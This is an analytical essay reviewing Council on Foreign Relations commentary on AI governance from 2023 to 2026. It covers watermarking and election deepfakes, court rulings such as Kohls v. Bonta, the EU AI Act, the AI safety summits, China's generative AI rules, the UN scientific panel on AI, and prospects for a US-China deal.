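Users of open models can remove watermarks. In Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, this took disabling one line of code. Propagandists can also forge watermarks, for example by adding one to a slightly edited photo of a real event so that detectors flag it as fake. Other people will use open models that never had watermarks, which are available online even in countries that require watermarking. Public trust in watermarks makes forged and missing ones more dangerous, because people will believe that a marked photo is fake or that an unmarked fake is real.

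Klyman and DiResta therefore proposed several further measures, which they called a tiered defense.

| Measure | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | Make deception harder for ordinary users | Skilled users can remove or forge them |
| Model fingerprints | A secret key inside a model identifies it even after others modify it, which helps developers trace how people remove watermarks | They identify a model, not a particular image or video |
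| Other detection methods | They look for traces of the generating process. An image model can often recreate another model's picture, but not a real photo | They need more research |
| Legislation | Covers AI-made sexual images of people who didn't consent, and holds platforms that help create child abuse material accountable | It doesn't cover political deception |

Srinivasan considers watermarks more accurate, and harder to erase or forge, than other ways of identifying AI content, so the other technical measures may be weaker than the watermarks they are supposed to support. Klyman and DiResta could answer that they wanted to keep watermarks and claimed only that other methods deserved research. But their post begins with elections, where the tiers help least, because voters can't tell from a fingerprint whether a video is real, and the legislation they propose concerns other harms.

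Congress has since adopted part of the legal tier of Klyman and DiResta's proposal. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act deals with publishing, while Klyman and DiResta also wanted the law to cover companies whose tools create abusive images.

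Rules on labeling have moved away from relying on watermarks alone. The EU AI Act requires machine-readable labels on AI-made content but lets providers use metadata or cryptographic methods as well, according to the Center for Data Innovation (2024). Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) focuses on Content Credentials, signed records of where a file came from. These let honest publishers show that their material is genuine, which is probably more achievable than marking every fake. But as Klyman and DiResta had warned, a bad actor can strip the record out.

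Newer research on how people react to labels raises a problem that better watermarks wouldn't solve. Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, reviews some of it in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). In two experiments from 2025 with 7,579 Americans, warning labels on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the posts' claims. Labels that just identified an image as AI-generated had little effect on people's willingness to share it. In another study, people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, so labels can also cast doubt on true information.

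### The Harris video

In late July 2024, Elon Musk reposted a video on X, the platform he owns, that dubbed one of Kamala Harris's campaign ads with an AI imitation of her voice. The fake Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Christopher Kohls, who made the video, had labeled it a parody, but Musk's caption was only "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. Musk's post had more than 123 million views within days, according to *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris* (Swenson, 2024), while the original had 22,000 (Taipei Times, 2024).

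Catherine Powell, a Fordham Law School professor and adjunct senior fellow at CFR, responded on August 1 in *Deepfake of Kamala Harris Reups Questions on Tech's Self-Regulation*. She wrote that Musk had "ostensibly" broken X's rule against deceptively altered media likely to cause widespread confusion. Federal rules on disclosing AI in political ads were still under development, which left platforms to regulate themselves. Powell also cited scholars who argue that online abuse falls disproportionately on women of color and that generative AI threatens representative democracy.

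The incident is good evidence that a platform can't be counted on to enforce its rules against its owner, but weaker evidence that the video confused anyone, since few politicians would describe themselves that way. Powell's other examples show how hard a general remedy would be. Rules for social media wouldn't have stopped the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice in January 2024 to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. A 2023 Republican ad showing an imagined second Biden term already carried a label saying that AI had made the images. Powell ends the post by saying that the country must find a way to protect "the tools of democracy", but doesn't propose one.

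In 2024, the Federal Election Commission left AI ads to existing law, which might not cover every kind of manipulated media, according to GZERO Media's *The FEC kicks AI down the road*. This is discouraging for Corrigan and Daniels's approach, because an agency that already oversaw elections chose not to go further.

### What courts and states did next

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had called for tougher rules after Musk's post, and he signed several bills that September. One of them, AB 2839, let anyone who received a "materially deceptive" image or recording about an election sue over it. Kohls challenged the law in court. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of it within weeks and struck it down in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

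Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But the law penalized fakes that could hurt a candidate and not ones that could help, and it allowed satire only with a disclaimer. California replied that it was regulating only content that looked authentic, and that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up. Mendez wasn't persuaded that corrections would fail, and pointed to evidence about two fact-checking tools from Musk's companies, Community Notes and Grok. So the ruling relies partly on the kind of self-regulation Powell distrusted, by the company that prompted the complaint.

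Another law, AB 2655, was a more direct answer to Powell. It would have required platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. If other courts agree, states can't make platforms remove such videos unless Congress changes Section 230.

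Other states kept legislating, and by June 2026, 31 states had election deepfake laws, according to the count Langehennig cites. Of these, 28 required disclosure and three prohibited certain deepfakes. Louisiana allows a fabricated ad if it carries a warning, and exempts ads about candidates for federal office. Maryland bans some deepfakes even with a warning, but only if the person acted knowingly or recklessly, intended to influence voters or had a similar aim, and caused or intended harm. Those conditions bring Maryland's law closer to what Mendez suggested, although it doesn't define the harm.

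Disclosure laws are also vulnerable in court. In September 2026 a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its law against one political committee and its organizer (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026). The law required disclaimers on negative ads with AI-generated content (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). Like California's, it treated attacks differently from praise, so a rule for all AI ads might fare better in court.

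Campaigns and their allies adopted the technology, often without disclosing it. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, cites a count of 220 AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, costing $137 million through October 11. According to Langehennig, about 7 in 10 of the ads the same researchers had found by early September carried no AI disclosure. But disclosure doesn't make an ad less misleading. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, playing a board game with a "Death to America" card. It disclosed its use of AI on screen and aloud, so it would have satisfied a typical disclosure rule.

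Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, want laws that target the lie rather than the technology. They argue that a narrow definition of AI would let people tell the same lie with another tool, while a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing. Corrigan and Daniels had similarly argued for regulating what people do with AI. The difficulty is that much political lying is legal, whether or not it involves AI.

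### Who should act

Corrigan and Daniels ask existing regulators to act first and Congress to fill the gaps. Klyman and DiResta assign the technical work to developers and researchers, and want legislators to deal with sexual images. Powell criticizes technology companies and mentions lawmakers who want tougher rules, but doesn't assign responsibility to anyone.

The right approach depends on the harm. The FAA can already keep an unsafe AI system out of an airliner, and Congress passed a law on intimate images. Political deepfakes are harder to regulate, because companies have little reason to act against their owners and courts have blocked some state laws against them. Mendez suggested that a state could still ban false statements about when, where or how to vote, or lies that actually interfere with voting. Such a law could cover the New Hampshire robocalls but would not cover the Harris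 video.

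## The EU AI Act, safety summits and China's AI rules

The European Union was introducing one law for almost every use of AI while American courts were blocking state laws on political deepfakes. China had regulated chatbots the year before, and Britain had started a series of international summits on AI safety. Net Politics covered these developments mainly in the roundup. CFR's index of the blog for late March to early September 2024, which includes the Seoul summit and the AI Act's final approval, lists no signed post with the Act, the summits or China's rules in its title, so the blog's views on them mostly appear as a sentence or two in a news item.

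### The EU AI Act

In the roundup of April 14, 2023, Segal expected the EU to pass its AI Act "in the coming months". The European Parliament approved it eleven months later, and the member states did so two months after that.

General-purpose models caused part of the delay. In a roundup on December 8, 2023, Duffy reported that talks had stalled because France, Germany and Italy wanted to protect their own AI developers. Mistral, a French AI company, had argued that the EU should regulate uses of AI but not the creation of foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many tasks). Corrigan and Daniels made a similar case for the United States the following summer, though Mistral had a commercial interest in the outcome. Parliament postponed a press conference on the deal hours before its scheduled start, and negotiators reached agreement late on December 8.

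Duffy described the agreement a week later. It divided general-purpose models into high and low impact. Makers of high-impact models would have to evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents, secure their data and disclose their energy efficiency. Experts thought at the time that the high-impact group would include only OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's new Gemini. The final law presumes that a model belongs in the stricter class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's diffusion rule. Many models have since passed 10²⁵.

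Duffy warned that the Act still faced "headwinds", and quoted Emmanuel Macron's complaint that the EU would "regulate things that we no longer produce or invent". Parliament approved the Act on March 13, 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the German internet industry association eco's *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2024).

Two days later, Duffy and Fendorf explained the Act's four levels of risk. The table corrects their account of the third.

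| Level of risk | Examples | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work and in schools; mass collection of facial images | Bans them, in some cases with exceptions |
| High | Certain systems in healthcare, transportation and law enforcement | Requires testing for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and measures to reduce risks in use |
| Limited | Chatbots; deepfakes | Requires disclosure that people are dealing with AI or with AI-made content |
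| Minimal or none | Spam filters | Adds almost nothing |

In their March item, Duffy and Fendorf wrote that developers and operators of limited-risk systems would have to explain how a system works and what data it uses, a much heavier duty than the disclosure the Act requires. They also described €7.5 million and €35 million as minimum fines, but those figures are part of the maximums. For the worst violations, a large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They applied the duty to report serious incidents to generative AI in general, although Duffy's December item had correctly limited it to the most powerful models. These errors would have badly misled a company lawyer who relied on the item, though most readers would still have got the right general idea.

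The item introduced the law as a "landmark" meant to promote fundamental rights. EDRi (2024), a European network of digital rights groups, wrote the next week that the law had "missed the mark" on human rights, especially those of migrants. Duffy and Fendorf mentioned the exceptions that let police use biometric surveillance in public, but didn't report that such groups objected to them. The only European critics they named in the three issues from December to March were Macron and Mistral, who both thought the EU was regulating too much.

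EU member states gave the AI Act final approval on May 21, 2024. The Net Politics roundup of May 24 led with the Seoul summit and had no item on the Act.

In December, Duffy forecast that enforcement would not begin until 2026. The March item, which had the bans coming first and the whole Act applying by 2027, was more accurate. As passed, the Act applied its bans from February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, and its rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026. High-risk AI inside already regulated products, such as medical devices, had until August 2027. Macron's argument had more effect on the Act after it passed than before. In November 2025, with technical standards late and European companies complaining about the cost, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for products.

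### From Bletchley Park to San Francisco

The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In that week's roundup, Duffy reported criticism that the summit focused too narrowly on the most advanced models and had not properly included independent researchers. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hoped that Britain could mediate between the United States, the EU and China, but his deputy, Oliver Dowden, said it wouldn't be appropriate for China to attend every session.

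Duffy listed two results: the American and British plans for AI safety institutes, and a shared view that disinformation was among the most immediate threats from AI. The item doesn't mention the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI's risks that twenty-eight countries, including China, signed. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, covered the declaration and two other results that Duffy left out: an expert panel on AI risks and a promise to meet again in six months. These omissions are serious because China's signature was the best evidence that Sunak's plan might work, and the panel's work became the International AI Safety Report, which has outlasted the summits' focus on safety.

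At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the US Commerce Department announced a group of safety institutes from the United States, the UK, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the EU. Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies also made voluntary promises. Duffy and Fendorf wrote that the companies would shut down their most advanced models if they couldn't control certain extreme risks, but had not specified which risks. The companies had, however, promised to define their limits before the next summit. The objection was still a good one, because more than a year later Brandt pointed out that nobody had agreed what counted as sufficient safeguards.

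Duffy and Fendorf also noticed that civil society had a "much lighter" presence than at Bletchley, and that most of the non-governmental participants were companies building large models. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from CSIS, another American think tank, was more favorable. It listed civil society among the participants and judged that the event had kept up the momentum from Bletchley. That is a weak test of success, because a summit could pass it with hardly anyone attending except officials and AI companies.

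The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. In the November 22 issue, Duffy and Fendorf reported that officials from eleven countries had agreed on a mission statement and made the United States the first chair, although it was unclear what the chair would do. The officials also announced $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, a problem Klyman and DiResta had written about that May, and published the results of a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which testers had examined before its release. The technical sessions covered AI-made content, testing foundation models and assessing their risks.

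Duffy and Fendorf wrote that the election two weeks earlier "hung over the event", though their roundup made no prediction. The organizers stressed that their work was bipartisan, but Trump's team viewed AI safety differently from the Biden administration.

Its doubts were justified. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and the UK declined to sign the final statement, while China signed. The hosts had already renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. The network survived but also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. Governments could still agree on testing models, the most technical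 part of the San Francisco agenda.

### China's rules for generative AI

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. Segal described them inconsistently in two items in the April 14 issue. The item on Alibaba's new chatbot correctly calls them draft guidelines, which would require a security review of every generative AI service. But the item on American policy says China had "passed" the rules, and that companies would have to make sure their products did not subvert state security.

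The law firm Clifford Chance's bulletin, *Tech Policy Horizon Scanner April 2023* (2023), lists the draft's strict requirements to ensure that AI-made content was "authentic and accurate", take responsibility for the legitimacy of training data, and register algorithms with regulators. Violators risked fines of up to 100,000 yuan, then about $14,500, and in serious cases could lose the right to operate. Chatbot makers could not honestly have promised accuracy, because language models regularly produce false statements that sound confident.

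The final version, the Interim Measures, was milder. The CAC and six other regulators issued it on July 10, 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), and it took effect on August 15. It required providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy and dropped the specific fine, though other Chinese laws still applied. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Fortune (2023) reported that research and technology developed for use abroad are exempt.

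*Access Alert* (2023), from the consultancy Access Partnership, sets out the main duties. Providers must pass a security review and register with the government. When they find illegal content, they must remove it, improve the algorithm and report it. They must also keep minors from becoming addicted to their services. The rules limit the security review to services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people, but a chatbot open to everyone will usually qualify. Content must also reflect "core socialist values", a requirement quoted in *China sets out new rules for generative AI*, a news digest from the Australian think tank ASPI.

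The rules were partly a relief for Chinese companies. Fortune reported that experts thought Alibaba, Baidu and others were waiting for the rules before opening their chatbots to the public. Baidu had given its Ernie chatbot to only about 650 business customers in March, and it opened Ernie to everyone two weeks after the rules took effect.

The roundup may not have covered the final version. CFR's list of its 2023 articles shows no roundup for July or August, though some entries are untitled. The subject came up again on May 24, 2024, when Duffy and Fendorf reported on a CAC chatbot trained on Xi Jinping's political philosophy. They wrote that developers could train models only on "a state-approved dataset", which overstates the law. The measures require data from lawful sources and leave companies to find and screen it.

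Klyman and DiResta give a better example of how the pressure works. In 2023 a model from the Chinese company iFlytek produced passages criticizing Mao Zedong. The company's shares fell 10 percent and its founder apologized publicly. Investors evidently feared much worse than a small fine. China has since added more rules, including a requirement from September 2025 that AI-made content carry both visible labels and hidden markings. Klyman and DiResta had expected this kind of mandate.

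### China's offer to other countries

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for a system to test AI's risks, an international institution to govern AI, help for developing countries, and opposition to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. Duffy wrote on October 20, 2023 that it was expected to bring together all 155 countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure program, which would make it one of the largest forums on AI governance. Duffy took the speech too much at face value. The initiative was a list of principles, and it produced no forum of 155 countries. In July 2025 China was still proposing a new body, a World AI Cooperation Organization.

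The roundup's next item reported that the United States had tightened controls on chip exports to China. The passage about groups that obstruct AI development was very likely aimed at those controls and the allies who supported them, though Duffy didn't connect the two.

In November 2024, the same week that the safety institutes met in San Francisco, the CAC held its annual World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which set up an AI committee of more than 170 experts under Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Duffy and Fendorf made a more definite judgment in the November 22 issue, writing that China "presents a deliberate alternative to cooperation with the United States" on technology standards. They pointed to China's talk of consensus and respect for each country's own policies, its ties with developing countries, and a new science initiative with Brazil, South Africa and the African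 Union.

That is a fair description of the Wuzhen conference, but China had also signed the declaration at Britain's summit a year earlier, and it later signed the one in Paris, which the United States would not. It has been building its own institutions while joining those led by others. In 2025, a government in Africa or Latin America was choosing less between two rival systems than between a Chinese offer and an American one that had become mostly about buying American technology.

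### The UN's scientific panel

Developing countries have also worked through the United Nations, whose new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026. Tony Oweke, a CFR research fellow, assessed the panel that June in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, which CFR published outside the blog. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so the assessment is partly a participant's account.

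Oweke's main argument is that such a panel has to listen to governments to earn their trust, which conflicts with the independence from governments it needs to earn scientists' trust. The UN's climate panel deals with this by having governments help choose the questions and approve the summaries, while experts assess the evidence. This makes the process slow, and a full cycle takes six or seven years.

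The AI panel has to report every year, and can publish shorter briefs between reports with less scientific checking. It also has much weaker links to governments than the climate panel does. Developing countries wanted a limited channel for official guidance and more say in nominating experts, but richer countries rejected anything that might let governments interfere. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology companies. Governments couldn't agree on how the panel should set its own rules, so the founding resolution left this out. In the climate panel, a body of all its member states decides such matters.

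An annual report is slow for AI but very fast for a UN body, and the panel probably had to give up some review to work that quickly. It is harder to say whether governments will accept conclusions they had no part in approving. The International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley, already gives them a regular summary of the evidence. The UN can add the standing that comes from including nearly every country, but Oweke's account suggests that the panel's design makes little use of it.

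### A deal between Washington and Beijing

On September 24, 2026, as Xi visited the White House, CFR senior fellow Chris McGuire argued that an agreement to limit AI development was "exceedingly unlikely" for now. His article, *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, was another that CFR published outside the blog. McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia.

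McGuire estimates that American labs are six months to a year ahead of Chinese labs. China still believes it can overtake them, and both governments consider leading in AI more important than reducing its risks. According to McGuire, two countries in that position have never agreed to limit a critical technology. Past nuclear agreements came either when the two sides were roughly equal overall or when one had concluded it could not win.

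The 1972 SALT I agreement is an example of the first kind. It froze a Soviet lead in the number of missiles but set no limit on warheads per missile, where the United States was ahead. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the main example of the second. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the treaty did not cover the sea- and air-launched missiles in which the Americans led. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted these terms because he had decided his country couldn't afford the arms race. McGuire concludes that Washington should first convince China that it can't catch up.

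The history supports McGuire's view of timing better than his view of what to do next. He can treat SALT I as a deal between equals only by setting one side's lead in missiles against the other's lead in warheads. Negotiators could try the same with AI, where the United States has better chips and China can build power plants faster. The Soviet precedent is also discouraging, since Soviet leaders changed their minds only after decades of competition and with a failing economy. If China responds to a wider gap by spending more, as it did after the chip controls, McGuire's route to an agreement could make the race more dangerous for years before it makes a deal possible.

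McGuire supports talks about risks, and narrower understandings are possible. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement set neither side back in the AI race, which is consistent with McGuire's argument.

### What 350 experts expected

CFR had asked a wider group about such a deal two months earlier. Brandt, Segal and two junior colleagues surveyed more than 350 people for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. CFR published it outside the blog on July 30, 2026, with funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. CFR describes the respondents as foreign policy leaders from around the world who know about AI, security, governance, civil society or law. The results therefore show what people in that field think and are weaker evidence on technical questions.

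Respondents predicted how coherent AI governance would be in 2035 on a scale from zero to 100. The average was 32, and more than 80 percent answered below 50. They split over how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI. Forty-six percent expected only two or three, and 54 percent expected dozens of states and other groups. Only one in ten answered near the middle. Brandt and Segal think the split may reflect a disagreement over whether progress will keep requiring more computing power, which few can afford.

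In a shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that respondents considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules. This is consistent with McGuire's view, because the most likely route can still be very unlikely.

The short article describes one finding less carefully than the full results do. It reports that more than 70 percent called a serious AI accident "the most likely trigger for change". In the full results, more than 70 percent thought that an accident or a binding treaty would make governance more coherent. Someone can expect an accident to have that effect while thinking that a treaty, an election or a war is more likely to come first.

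Three quarters of respondents expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over governments. Brandt and Segal write that this is "already coming true" and cite the AI executives who joined world leaders at the Group of Seven summit in June 2026. That month, the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to shut off its two best models for everyone. The companies may well be gaining power, but attending a summit is weak evidence of it when one government can shut down a company's main product in a day.
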